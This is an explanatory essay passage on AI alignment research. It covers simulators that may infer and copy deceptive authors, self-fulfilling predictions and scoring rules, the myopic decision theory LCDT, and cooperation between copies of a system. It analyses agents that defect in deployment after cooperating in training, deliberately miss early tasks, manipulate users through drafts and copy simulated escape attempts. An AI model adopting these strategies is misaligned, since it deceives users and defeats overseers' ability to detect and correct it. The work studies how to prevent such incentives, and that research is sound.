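The discussion of Bob and HCH assumes that the simulator is given the identity of the agent whose action it predicts. Often it has only some text and must infer the author. Suppose that 1% of the advisers who might have written a set of letters are deceivers, and that a deceiver is 20 times as likely as an honest adviser to write letters like these. The odds that a deceiver wrote them are then 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/(20 + 99), or about 17%.

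The simulator is right to assign this probability if the figures are accurate, but a reader who wanted an honest adviser gets a deceiver about one time in six. Suppose that at some point in the next letter a lie would benefit the adviser, and that a deceiver writes the false sentence there with probability 0.9, while an honest adviser writes it by mistake with probability 0.01. A simulator that samples from its prediction then outputs the false sentence about 16% of the time. A simulator that picks the likelier of the true and false sentences outputs the true one, unless the deceivers' share is above 55%.

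Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions to show why the simulator need not settle on one author at the start. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A dialogue agent may only produce answers that fit its earlier ones, so regenerating its final reply sometimes yields a different object. For the simulator of the letters, both kinds of adviser likewise remain possible until the text favours one.

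What the simulator has already written then affects what it writes next. If it has sampled the false sentence and treats it as part of the letters, the probability that the author is a deceiver rises from 17% to about 95%, and the following sentences will mostly be those of a deceiver defending his lie. If it has sampled the true sentence, the probability falls to about 2%, but only because a lie would have helped a deceiver at that point. Where a deceiver would write the same thing as an honest adviser, a truthful sentence leaves the probability at 17%. A long record of honesty when lying would gain nothing therefore does little to rule out the scheming adviser, who is saving his one large lie for next spring.

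A user also cannot ensure an honest author by putting "from an honest adviser" at the top of the letter, because deceivers use this phrase too. If they use it twice as often as honest advisers do, adding it raises the probability that the author is a deceiver from 17% to 29%.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends the worry to authors who may not exist yet. Someone might ask a predictor for a text that no human could easily have written, such as a complete solution to the alignment problem that appeared today. The paper argues that the most likely explanation for such a text may be that a malign superintelligent AI already exists. A faithful predictor would then output what that AI would write, which could include any deception the AI found useful.

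A rough calculation shows how a very unlikely author can become the most likely source of a text. Suppose the chance that a malign superintelligence exists is one in a million, the chance that it would then publish the text is 1%, and the chance that humans would otherwise produce it is one in a billion. The probability is then one in 100 million for the AI and one in a billion for humans, so the text is ten times likelier to come from the AI. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the last one, but the pattern is general. The more a request exceeds what trusted authors can do, the more probability it shifts to authors whom nobody has reason to trust. According to the paper, predictors will probably begin predicting malign superintelligences before any exist, because such evidence raises their probability above its starting value.

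A predictor may also draw such inferences from its own writing. In one of the paper's examples, a model completes the words "This article was written by" with what the paper interprets as an AI's name. The paper suggests that the model may have noticed that the article looked machine-written, or that a byline so late in an article is typical of AI authors. A predictor that concludes it is continuing an AI's text will predict what it thinks an AI would write next, which depends on the kind of AI it infers.

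In principle, the remedy is to give the predictor a context that only a trustworthy author could have produced. Such a context is easier to build for a private letter from 1950 than for the solution to an unsolved problem. It is especially hard to build for simulating HCH, because there are no authentic HCH transcripts to build one from.

### When the prediction is imperfect

Even a simulator that has correctly identified the agent it is predicting, and whose agent is honest, will make errors. There is a simple bound on how much small errors can change the outcome. Let ε be the largest difference, at any step, between the probabilities that the simulator and the agent assign to any set of actions after the same history. Then, at each step, an action can be drawn from each distribution so that the two draws agree with probability at least 1 − ε.

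Suppose the agent and the simulator run side by side, with their actions drawn in this way and their surroundings responding identically to identical actions. As long as their actions have matched so far, they face the same history, so the chance that they diverge at the next step is at most ε. Summed over T steps, the chance that they ever diverge is at most Tε. An event can occur in one run and not the other only if the two have diverged, so its probability under the simulator differs from its probability under the agent by at most Tε. For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.00001, the difference is at most 1 percentage point.

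The bound does not limit how bad the outcome can be once the imitator has diverged from the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, stress that a single mistake can lead to completely different events. They cite Ross and Bagnell's result that the bound on errors is T²ε for an imitator trained only on situations its demonstrator encountered. The extra factor of T arises because an imitator that reaches an unfamiliar situation may err at every later step. With the same figures as before, 1% of runs with up to 1,000 errors each gives an average of up to 10 errors per run. Ross and Bagnell reduce the bound to Tε with a better training method, but only in environments where it is approximately possible to recover from a mistake.

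Cohen and colleagues remark that a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. If the honest adviser would ruin the firm with a lie once in a billion runs, the Tε bound allows his simulator to do so once in a hundred.

They therefore designed an imitator that keeps unlikely events unlikely. It maintains a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead. If any model in the set gives a certain lie by the adviser zero probability, the imitator never writes that lie on its own. In a toy example with about half a million models, an imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of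 a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations clearly departed from their tastes. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, and a client needed a restaurant on about 12,300 of them. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left.

The general result is that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the bound on the imitator's probability falls slowly as the event becomes rarer. The result requires that the true demonstrator be among the models the imitator considers, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. It also requires a demonstrator who can answer when asked, so it could cover an imitator of a real adviser whom the owner can telephone, but not an imitator of HCH.

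The bound of Tε does not depend on where errors fall, but their placement can matter more than their number. Suppose the 1,000 steps are sentences, and only one, about the reserves, decides whether the owner signs. If errors are spread evenly, that sentence is wrong with a probability of 0.00001. But an accuracy test usually measures the average error, and the bound still holds if ε is only the average over the 1,000 sentences. A system could therefore copy 999 sentences perfectly and get the sentence about the reserves wrong 1% of the time, which would mislead the owner a thousand times as often without changing the test score.

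Rare opportunities make this worse. Suppose that only one run in 10,000 contains a sentence that could decide the firm's fate, and that the system lies every time it meets one. Its error rate is then one in ten million sentences, a hundredth of the permitted rate. The probability of a decisive lie, averaged over all runs, is only 0.01%, well within the bound, even though the system is certain to lie in the runs where a lie could decide the firm's fate.

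A simulator that aims only to match its target has no reason to make more errors where a lie would be useful, because all errors count against it equally. Errors that cluster there are therefore some evidence that it has another goal. The people who use the simulator can also create this pattern. An operator who generates twenty letters and sends the most reassuring one will favor letters whose random errors happen to be reassuring.

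Yudkowsky's objection about imperfect Bobs does not depend on such clustering, because even random errors add up over enough work. If a system imitated all 1,111,111 humans in HCH one by one with an ε of 0.00001, Tε would be about 11, and a bound above 1 on a probability rules out nothing. Lowering the bound to 1% would require an ε of about nine in a billion. Hubinger insisted that he was not proposing such an assembly. In his plan, the recursion exists only in the target, and a single system predicts the final answer directly, so T counts final answers, not simulated humans. ε is then no longer multiplied by the number of simulated humans, but it is still unknown, because nobody has the true answers to compare with the predictions.

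### What is gained even if the simulated agent deceives

Shimi and Hubinger expected myopia to help even if the simulated agent was deceptive. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, they argue that a system that has to simulate HCH explicitly should be easier to understand than a model found by search that behaves like HCH. Shimi added in the comments that the simulator has no incentive to hide its "internal thought" about how the simulation works, so it would not try to mislead researchers who examine it. He called this a very small comfort.

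He also pointed out that users of a simulator can change whom they simulate. An owner who distrusts the adviser's letters can give the simulator the same accounts and ask what an honest auditor would write. If the simulated auditor writes that the reserves will run out in March, she has learned something about the adviser. A simulator whose only goal is to match the auditor has no reason to distort this comparison, whereas one colluding with the adviser would make the auditor agree with the adviser. Being able to switch is valuable, but the owner still has to find an auditor whom she has reason to trust and whom the simulator can predict well.

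Collman was not persuaded that a simulator with no incentive to hide its workings would be easier to understand, since it would have no incentive to display them either. The simulator has to run its model of HCH but doesn't have to understand it. It could simply pass a question to an unreadable function and return the answer, and the same pressures that make a trained model opaque could produce such a function.

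Shimi replied that a competitive simulator would have to break the human down into parts within a causal model, and that researchers would at least know which part of the model represented the human. Collman shared the intuition but doubted it would hold. Predicting a particular person may depend largely on a general model of people, which could be spread throughout the system, and a learned causal model can be as counterintuitive as any neural network.

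The simulated adviser may also have a motive to hide his thoughts, even if the simulator has none. If the simulator predicts him by reproducing his reasoning step by step, and he suspects that someone is reading his thoughts, a faithful reproduction will include his efforts to disguise them. Byrnes raised a more extreme possibility, in which the imitated process is clever enough to work out that it is running in a simulation and tries to break out. The simulator would not have the goal of helping it escape, but would copy the attempt for as long as doing so gave the best match.

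## Predictions that can change what they predict

Under Premise 2, nothing the output causes can change whether the output matches. This is true when the simulator fills in a letter from 1950, but false when the agent it predicts reads the prediction before acting. The simulator can then raise its score either by predicting the agent better or by making the agent easier to predict.

Suppose the adviser is now honest, and the firm's reserves are running out. Each month he reads the simulator's draft of his letter before he writes it. The draft is either the false sentence "The reserves are sound" or a warning. If it is the false sentence, 90% of the time he trusts it and copies it without checking the accounts, and otherwise he writes something that matches neither draft. If it is a warning, he checks the accounts and writes a warning too, but uses the draft's exact words only 30% of the time.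 Without a draft, he would also write a warning, in those same words 30% of the time, and would never write the false sentence.

A simulator that accounts for the effects of its draft outputs the false draft, because that draft matches what the adviser writes 90% of the time instead of 30%. It chooses the output x that maximises P(A = x | do(x)), the probability that the adviser writes x if the simulator outputs x. Its only goal is still a match, so premise 1 holds. But it now gains from the adviser's false belief, so by premise 4 it has a reason to deceive him.

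This is worse than copying a deceiver's lies, because choosing an honest agent to simulate does not prevent it. Value myopia doesn't prevent it either, since the false draft brings its benefit within the month. Only consequence-blindness would remove the incentive, because the simulator would then ignore how its draft affects him.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The topic page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* on the forum LessWrong defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that makes itself more likely by affecting its surroundings, and a self-refuting prophecy as one that makes itself less likely. The false draft is self-fulfilling. So is a published forecast of a bank run, if depositors stay calm when the forecast is low and panic when it is high. Suppose a forecast of 2% produces a 2% chance of a run, and a forecast of 98% produces a 98% chance. Both forecasts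 are accurate, so a forecaster who wants only accuracy has no reason to prefer the 2% forecast.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows why such a forecaster may want to influence events. It charges (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected charge is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. The second term is 0.25 for an event with even odds and about 0.02 for an event with odds of 2% or 98%. A forecaster with no influence can reduce only the first term, but one with influence can also reduce the second by pushing q towards 0 or 1. As Hudson (2025) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules*, every strictly proper scoring rule has this feature. (A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest report is the only best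 report when forecasts have no effects.)

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A prediction of 90% is too high because the patient then gets the extra care, and a prediction of 20% is too low because the patient doesn't. Under the Brier score, a prediction of exactly 70% has an expected penalty of 0.13, because the patient gets no extra care and the risk is 90%. A prediction just above 70% has an expected penalty of about 0.41, because the extra care lowers the risk to 20%. The best-scoring prediction is therefore 70%, which is wrong and leaves the patient at the higher risk.

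Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) tells a story about this problem. The Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary machine that learns to predict whatever people ask it about. An engineer in the story points out that the machine's answer is not really separate from the event it predicts. Asking how likely the event is, given that the machine predicts it, may then amount to asking how likely the event is given that it happens, and that probability is always 1. Shimi and Hubinger later used the name as a verb in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, writing that a myopic simulator has no incentive "to Predict-O-Matic its user".

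A predictor may not need a detailed concept of itself to make such predictions. The follow-up post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a Predict-O-Matic with only a fuzzy outside view of itself, and argues that a belief in "superpredictors" could be enough. For example, if the machine's world model includes a box on a desk whose forecasts always come true, then a good guess about what the box will say is also evidence about what will happen. The machine can reason this way without recognising that it is the box.

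A predictor trained only on old records never sees its outputs change anything, so one might expect it to ignore such effects. Hudson lists four ways in which it could come to exploit them anyway:

- It may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score.
- It may learn from historical data and then carry what it learned into a setting where it has influence.
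- Developers may build it by some method other than gradient descent, the usual procedure of adjusting a system in small steps to reduce its error.
- Some other selection pressure may act on it in addition to gradient descent.

For the last of these, Hudson cites *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own data. The selection pressure was population-based training, in which developers train many copies of a system and replace the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Suppose they do this with simulators of the honest adviser, each trained to match one letter at a time with no weight on the future. One happens to write soothing drafts. Over a year it matches about 90% of his letters and the others match about 30%, so the developers copy it, although none of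 the simulators planned to influence anyone. This matters in practice wherever outputs are reused as data, as when developers train a language model on text that an earlier model wrote.

### Missing on purpose

The reward for the false draft is immediate. The LCDT post, by contrast, describes a problem called Iterated Imitation, in which a system has to give up matching a human's actions now to make the human more predictable later. There are n rounds. In each of the first n − 1, the system knows what the human will do and earns 1 for doing the same. A match in the last round earns 2n. If the system has matched in none of the earlier rounds, the human copies whatever it does in the last one. Otherwise, the human chooses between two actions at random.

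A system that always tries to match earns n − 1 in the early rounds. It then has an even chance of winning 2n, so its expected total is (n − 1) + n = 2n − 1. A system that deliberately misses every early round earns nothing until the end and then wins 2n for certain. With five rounds, matching earns 9 on average and missing earns 10. Missing only some of the early rounds is worse than either, because it gives up points without making the human predictable.

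The advantage is 1 for any number of rounds, n, because the final prize grows with n. With five rounds, deliberate failure is the better strategy only if the last match is worth more than 8, and the post sets it at 10. The example therefore shows that such an incentive is possible, not that it is common. But where the incentive exists, the system's early outputs are misleading. In the example, the system can predict what the human will do in the first four rounds but outputs something else, so anyone who treats those outputs as its best predictions will underestimate its ability.

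The system can also make its target more predictable by changing its own workings. An ordinary causal reasoner that imitates HCH would simplify its internal model of HCH if it could. Nobody can run the real HCH, so the system compares its output with this model. Suppose the model recommends a bridge with probability 3/4 and rejects it with probability 1/4. The system's best output is to recommend the bridge, which matches the model 3/4 of the time. If the system edits the model so that every simulated human recommends the bridge, its output matches every time. The person who asked about the bridge then can't learn from the answer whether HCH would recommend it.

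The same reasoner has no such motive when it imitates a human outside itself and can edit only its own decision procedure. It would already choose the action most likely to match the human's, so a new procedure could not improve its score.

### How LCDT removes the incentive

LCDT is Shimi and Hubinger's answer to these problems. It changes what the system assumes about its influence at the moment of choice, in four steps:

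1. The system draws a causal diagram of its situation and marks every decision that an agent makes, including its own later decisions.
2. It traces each path from its present decision to another marked decision, and cuts the last link before that decision.
3. It fills in each cut decision with fixed probabilities. To get them, it starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for what it is itself about to do, and averages the other agent's responses over that prior. The result stays the same whichever option the system is considering.
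4. It works out the expected utility of each option in the altered diagram, picks the best and carries it out in the real world.

The system cuts the links only when it makes a decision. Its general model of the world keeps them, so the system can still represent how people respond to its outputs and keep learning about those responses.

In Iterated Imitation, the links from the system's answers to the last human's choice disappear. An early match is worth 1 and an early miss 0, and neither seems to affect the last round. The system therefore matches in every early round and expects 9 in total, one less than the ordinary reasoner gets. Shimi and Hubinger accept the lower total because they want the system to be "dumber" than most decision theories in this respect.

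If the system can edit its model of HCH, LCDT cuts the links from the editing decision to each simulated human. Editing then appears to change nothing, so the system is indifferent to it. The post assumes that an indifferent system will do whatever takes the least effort, which is to leave the model alone. Indifference is weaker than an aversion to editing, because a small benefit of some other kind could be enough to make the system edit the model.

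The training-and-deployment problem takes more arithmetic. Recall that the agent earns 1 for defecting in training, which ends the run, and 4 for defecting in deployment, and that it cannot tell which stage it is in. Take one stage of each kind, and let p be the probability that the agent defects whenever it has to choose. It defects in training with probability p and in deployment with probability (1 − p)p, so its expected earnings are

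p + 4p(1 − p) = 5p − 4p².

This is highest at p = 5/8, where the agent expects 25/16, or about 1.56, compared with 1 if it always defected. The post reports that most analyses give a defection probability of 1/3. That figure apparently comes from the classic absent-minded driver puzzle, in which the driver earns 0 for leaving the motorway at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for missing both. It is right for those payoffs but not for the post's. The mistake doesn't affect the post's main point, because at 5/8 the agent still sometimes cooperates in the hope of defecting later.

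If the agent uses the best fixed probability of defecting, that probability is low when deployment stages greatly outnumber training stages. The post allows that it might instead approach 1. With one training stage and 100 deployment stages, the best probability is about 4.8%. The agent then gets through training 95% of the time and is almost certain to defect at some point afterwards. More deployment stages give the agent more reason to wait, so the incentive to deceive is larger than the post suggests.

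An LCDT agent always defects. In training, its action takes effect through the overseer, and LCDT cuts that link, so defecting and cooperating seem equally good there. In deployment, defecting earns 4 and cooperating at the last stage earns nothing. As long as the agent thinks it might be in deployment, defecting is better, so it also defects in training, as Shimi and Hubinger wanted.

Shimi and Hubinger tried several similar theories and found them worse. If the system cuts a path only after the path has passed through one other decision, it again misses on purpose and edits its model of HCH. If it cuts the links between all agents, not just its own links to them, it can no longer model HCH, because it assumes that no copy can influence another. They also tried a paranoid version, in which other agents respond in whatever way is worst for the system. In several of the problems, that system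 expects to do equally badly whatever it chooses.

### What the fixed prior leaves in place

Shimi and Hubinger admit they don't know how a system should compute the prior in step 3, but the prior doesn't affect these results. They say it can matter only if the system directly affects some later quantity and also influences an agent that affects the same quantity. The honest adviser who reads drafts is such a case, because the draft and his letter together determine whether there is a match.

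Let r be the prior probability that the simulator outputs the false draft. An LCDT simulator assigns probability 0.9r to the adviser writing the false sentence and 0.3(1 − r) to the adviser writing the exact warning, whichever draft the simulator outputs. It therefore outputs the false draft if r is above one quarter. If r is one half, for example, these probabilities are 45% and 15%, so the simulator outputs the false draft. The adviser reads it, believes it and usually copies it.

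This simulator has no incentive to deceive the adviser, because it assumes that its draft cannot affect him. But its estimate of what he will write already includes the effect of false drafts it expects to output. As with the bank, its expectation is self-fulfilling, whether it is certain that it will output the false draft or the warning. LCDT can therefore remove the incentive to deceive, but the simulator can still output a falsehood because it expected to.

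The prior also affects how far the system plans. One commenter worked out, and Shimi confirmed, that a system that expects to do nothing after its present choice will never start a plan with several steps. It may also never start a line of thought with several steps, which would make it much less capable. If it expects to keep deciding as it does now, it can begin a long project, such as a paperclip factory, and rely on its later self to continue, as long as no agent stands between the first step and the result. Shimi conceded that this is a problem for an LCDT agent that must solve problems directly, but he expected one that simulates HCH to be able to think things through.

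### The burnt kite and other objections

Joe Collman raised the most persistent objections under the LCDT post. In one, an LCDT agent can either remark on the weather or burn a person's kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. The agent must assume that its choice does not change the probabilities of these three actions. After burning the kite, it may be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that the person is still flying it. Collman thought the problem was general, because almost anything an agent does changes what other agents can do later. In his view, an LCDT agent would therefore have to believe that it has no effect on anything in order to believe consistently that it does not influence other agents.

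Shimi replied that the altered diagram contains no contradiction. The agent consults only that diagram when it decides, and the diagram no longer contains the facts that would reveal the cuts. The researcher Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar designs, pictured the person miming, holding a string with no kite on the end. He pointed out that a causal model of this kind always produces a score for each option, though the score may be garbage. Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence and asked what harm it would do.

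Collman suggested that the agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it would assume that its later self will act the same way regardless. More generally, it might accept terrible effects on people in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. This did not worry Hubinger, because an agent that would delete itself would do so in training, where people could correct it. He added that an agent whose goal is to imitate HCH would not delete itself, because HCH would not. The second reply is better for a simulator, whose objective leaves little room for other gains. The first assumes that people could tolerate the harm happening once, and Collman still thought that training such an agent might be dangerous.

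He also noticed that the agent's choice can depend on how someone draws the diagram. If an arrow leads directly from "delete yourself" to "available memory", deletion looks useful. If the arrow passes through the memory that the agent's later self will occupy, LCDT cuts it and deletion looks pointless. The two diagrams describe the same facts, so a safety property that holds in only one of them is hard to rely on.

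Another of Collman's examples involves two buttons. The agent expects a person to press one of them, and swaps the wiring so that each button does what the other used to do. LCDT allows the agent to plan this because the swap affects only what happens after the press, not which button the person presses. The person presses the button with a false belief about what it does, and this belief serves the agent's goal. Shimi thought this was closer to open defection than to deception, because an agent that believes it cannot influence observers has no reason to hide the wiring from them. Collman agreed that the agent would not try to hide the swap, but it would have no reason to reveal it either. If developers correct every such trick they find in training, only those they miss will remain.

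LCDT also depends on correctly marking which decisions belong to agents, and according to the post, all its guarantees disappear otherwise. If a system models a human as a mass of interacting cells, none of which is an agent, LCDT has no causal links to cut. One commenter imagined such a system reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but that it had found inputs to some "deterministic biological neural nets" that produce the results it wants. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a learned model of the world would mark agents by default, because the concept is so useful for prediction. They also suggested training the system to copy the human habit of treating things as agents, which errs on the side of marking too many. Holtman thought that even imperfect marking would suppress some manipulation. Even with correct marking, LCDT does not remove incentives that don't depend on causal influence,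 such as those that can arise between copies of one system.

The objection that troubled Hubinger most concerns agents inside the simulation. To predict HCH accurately, a system may have to run a component that behaves like a human answering questions. If that component behaves like an agent on every input, any reasonable test will classify it as one. LCDT then requires the system to assume that it cannot influence this part of its own computation. Suppose an adjustment to the simulation would produce a particular result with probability 0.99, but takes effect through that component. The system might still assign that result a probability of 0.5, and so misjudge which adjustments would improve its prediction.

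Hubinger called this "a real concern". He stressed that the goal of imitating an agent is not a problem in itself, and that the problem arises only when the system runs agents internally. An LCDT system would try to predict HCH without running any. He thought this might even be safer, though it might also be impossible to do efficiently. Collman replied that a system that doesn't aim to create agents may still create them as a side effect, and that complete indifference to influencing agents seems incompatible with reliably avoiding their creation. Hubinger hoped that later mathematical work would show how to divide a decision into smaller computations and mark each correctly. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether an LCDT simulator could be both accurate and efficient on the task its designers most wanted it to do.

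Holtman placed LCDT in a wider family of designs he called counterfactual planners. Such an agent starts with an accurate causal model, deliberately makes it less accurate, plans in the altered model and then acts in the real world. LCDT alters the model by cutting links. Researchers had already used causal influence diagrams, which show what parts of its surroundings an agent has an incentive to control, to study how removing paths from an agent's model removes such incentives. Holtman's own designs keep the model of the outside world as it is and represent the agent's computer as running other software. He and Collman agreed that this is the more coherent fiction.

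The comparison clarifies where LCDT would work. If a human gives the agent its rewards, the agent assumes that it cannot affect them, so a random policy looks as good as any other. If a sensor gives the rewards, the agent can pursue them normally but loses much of its incentive to manipulate bystanders. Holtman judged LCDT useful but imperfect, on a par with limiting how far ahead a system plans or making it heavily discount the future. His first example of deception that remains under LCDT was a footballer who kicks to the side the goalkeeper does not expect. The example failed because the goalkeeper moves without having seen the kick, so there is no link to cut. He accepted the correction and said the example would need a goalkeeper who learns from earlier shots.

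### Hiding the prediction from the people it could influence

Holtman also compared LCDT with counterfactual oracles, a design associated with Stuart Armstrong for systems that only answer questions. LCDT cuts the last link in each chain from the system's output to a human decision, while a counterfactual oracle cuts the first. The oracle's operators pick a small share of its answers at random, hide them from everyone and score only those. Nobody can react to a hidden answer, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

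The counterfactual oracle works for the honest adviser. If he reads no draft, he writes the exact warning 30% of the time and never writes the false sentence, so the oracle outputs the warning. LCDT may fail here because it fills in his decision using a prior about drafts he does read, whereas the oracle uses the case in which he reads nothing. In Hudson's hospital, the oracle would predict a 90% risk of death, assuming that doctors who see no prediction give no extra care. This is the number the doctors need, even though the prediction would turn out wrong once they gave the patient that care.

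The design has drawbacks. If the operators hide 1% of the answers, they have to ask 100 questions on average for each one they can score. The answers also describe a world in which nobody has read them, so they become a poor guide when many people act on the same forecast. A simulator of HCH does not need this design, because HCH is hypothetical and cannot read anything. Premise 2 could still fail for such a simulator if the model were edited, but not because a reader changed his mind.

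A related approach is to ask for predictions under stated conditions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the probability of many infections above one half. Distancing prevents them, and without it they occur, so every unconditional forecast is wrong. But the forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it, whatever the government does afterwards. In general, the stated condition must account for all the influence the forecast has on the outcome. The paper proves that the causal diagram alone guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the diagram meets this requirement.

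Even when a correct forecast exists, a false one may score better. Hudson gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, which can be applied to the firm's owner. She must choose between two investments, the first with a 0.5 probability of success and the second with 0.25, and she will choose whichever the predictor rates higher. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest, she picks the first investment and its expected score is about −0.69. If it claims that the first has only a 20% chance, she picks the second, whose result is easier to predict, and its expected score is about −0.56. The false claim is never scored, because she never makes the first investment.

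This is an incentive to deceive in a system whose only goal is accuracy. It arises even though the conditions fully account for the prediction's influence, because the predictor can still affect which condition comes true. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is one predictor and the owner always takes the option that looks best.

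### Changing the score

Hudson's remedy is to use two predictors and score each by its own accuracy minus the other's. If both are honest about the second investment and the owner picks it, they are equally accurate and both score 0. Steering her towards a more predictable choice therefore gains them nothing. Lying also becomes risky. Suppose one predictor claims that the first investment has a 20% chance while the other honestly gives 50%. The owner goes by the more favourable forecast for each investment, so she picks the first. The honest predictor's expected score is then about 0.22, and the liar's is about −0.22. Hudson proves that in equilibrium, when neither predictor can gain by changing its report alone, the owner always makes the choice she would make if she knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can make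 honesty optimal, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without the zero-sum score became the most accurate at predicting the outcome of the action the user chose, because they steered the user towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy over all the actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures. A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. One version of the zero-sum training, which compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, removed more of the steering than training that only took away the reward for it. The proofs assume that the predictors all know the true probabilities, which real predictors would not,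 and the experimental setting is far simpler than a firm or a hospital.

Competition of this kind needs a decision-maker with a list of options. For ordinary forecasts, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied how far honesty and high scores can diverge. They call a prediction a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after they announce it. The best-scoring report is generally not a fixed point. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on them, some scores can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired. They show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, which is discouraging for a simulator of letters, since a letter can take an enormous number of forms. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also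 studies yes-or-no predictions but adds audits. Even with audits, strictly proper scores reward manipulation, but a simple class of other scores does not.

Boeken and colleagues propose a more direct correction. The Brier score rewards influence because of the term q(1 − q), which shrinks as the event becomes more predictable. They would penalize the forecaster only for an estimate of the error itself, which for the Brier score is (f − q)². An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero however uncertain the event is, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable.

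Nobody observes q, but for a yes-or-no event it can be enough to observe two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, under the same forecast f. The product (f − y₁)(f − y₂) then averages to (f − q)². A hospital could collect such pairs from its many similar patients, but a firm that can fail only once provides a single outcome. The correction also doesn't help choose between forecasts that would each prove accurate if made. If a 2% forecast and a 98% forecast of a bank run are both accurate in this sense, each has an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster still has no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely.

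## Uncertainty about one's situation and cooperation between copies

A system that values only its present score can act as if it cared about the future, even without a draft, forecast or edited model through which to causally influence what it predicts. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that gives the next episode no weight should press it. But it may hold back if it thinks that other copies of itself decide as it does, or if it doesn't know which episode it is in.

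### Copies that decide alike

Suppose a fresh copy of the agent runs in each episode. A press lowers the next copy's reward, so each copy's reward depends on its own choice and its predecessor's.

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| This copy presses | −9 | 1 |
| This copy refrains | −10 | 0 |

In either column, pressing is better by 1, and the copy cannot change the column because its predecessor has already acted. But copies that run the same reasoning on the same problem will presumably reach the same answer. Then either both press and this copy gets −9, or both refrain and it gets 0, so refraining looks better by 9. Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning superrationality. (At this point the post has such agents "press the button", but its argument requires them to refrain.)

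The copies need not be identical. If an agent assigns probability c to its predecessor having made the same choice, pressing is worth 1 − 10c and refraining is worth −10(1 − c), so refraining is better once c exceeds 0.55.

This calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence of what its predecessor did. An agent that counts only what its choice causes will press no matter how similar the copies are. An LCDT agent will press too, because LCDT is a form of causal decision theory and the links it cuts don't affect the result here. The cooperation may also break down if the copies know their episode numbers. The first copy has no predecessor, so it gains nothing by refraining and presses. The second copy can work this out, so it has no reason to refrain either, and the same reasoning applies to each later copy.

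It is less clear what copies would gain by cooperating to deceive. Xu first suggests existence, since training may heavily change the system if a copy reveals a fault. Xu also suggests deployment, which may be unlikely for any one copy but enormously valuable to it.

One commenter thought that current training methods discourage this cooperation. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it earns more reward than usual. A copy that presses the button gets credit for the extra 1, but the resulting reduction in reward comes in a later episode, where training evaluates a different choice. The commenter therefore expected reward-seeking systems to defect against one another if developers trained them in sufficiently similar settings with several agents. Selection among whole systems could instead favor cooperation, because a line of copies that all refrain outscores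 a line that all press.

### Not knowing which episode it is

Now suppose a press takes 10 from every copy in an episode after the 1,000th, including the copy that pressed if it is one of them. Let p be the probability an agent assigns to being in one of those later episodes. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10p to the agent and refraining is worth 0, so it refrains if p is above 10%.

This is the same formula as for an agent that gives the next episode a weight of γ. An agent that doesn't care about the future, but thinks there is a 20% chance it is past the 1,000th episode, makes the same choice as an agent that gives the next episode a weight of 0.2. A run of just 1,112 episodes is enough to reach the threshold if the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent doesn't need superrationality either, since it fears a loss that its own press would cause.

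Xu's other example has two players, Alice and Bob, who each cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Neither cares about anything beyond this game, so they defect. Now suppose that their rewards are swapped half the time. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 0.5 on average by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets −1 by defecting and 0.5 on average by cooperating. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, as it is for any swap probability above one third. Xu compares the effect to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what place in society they will have.

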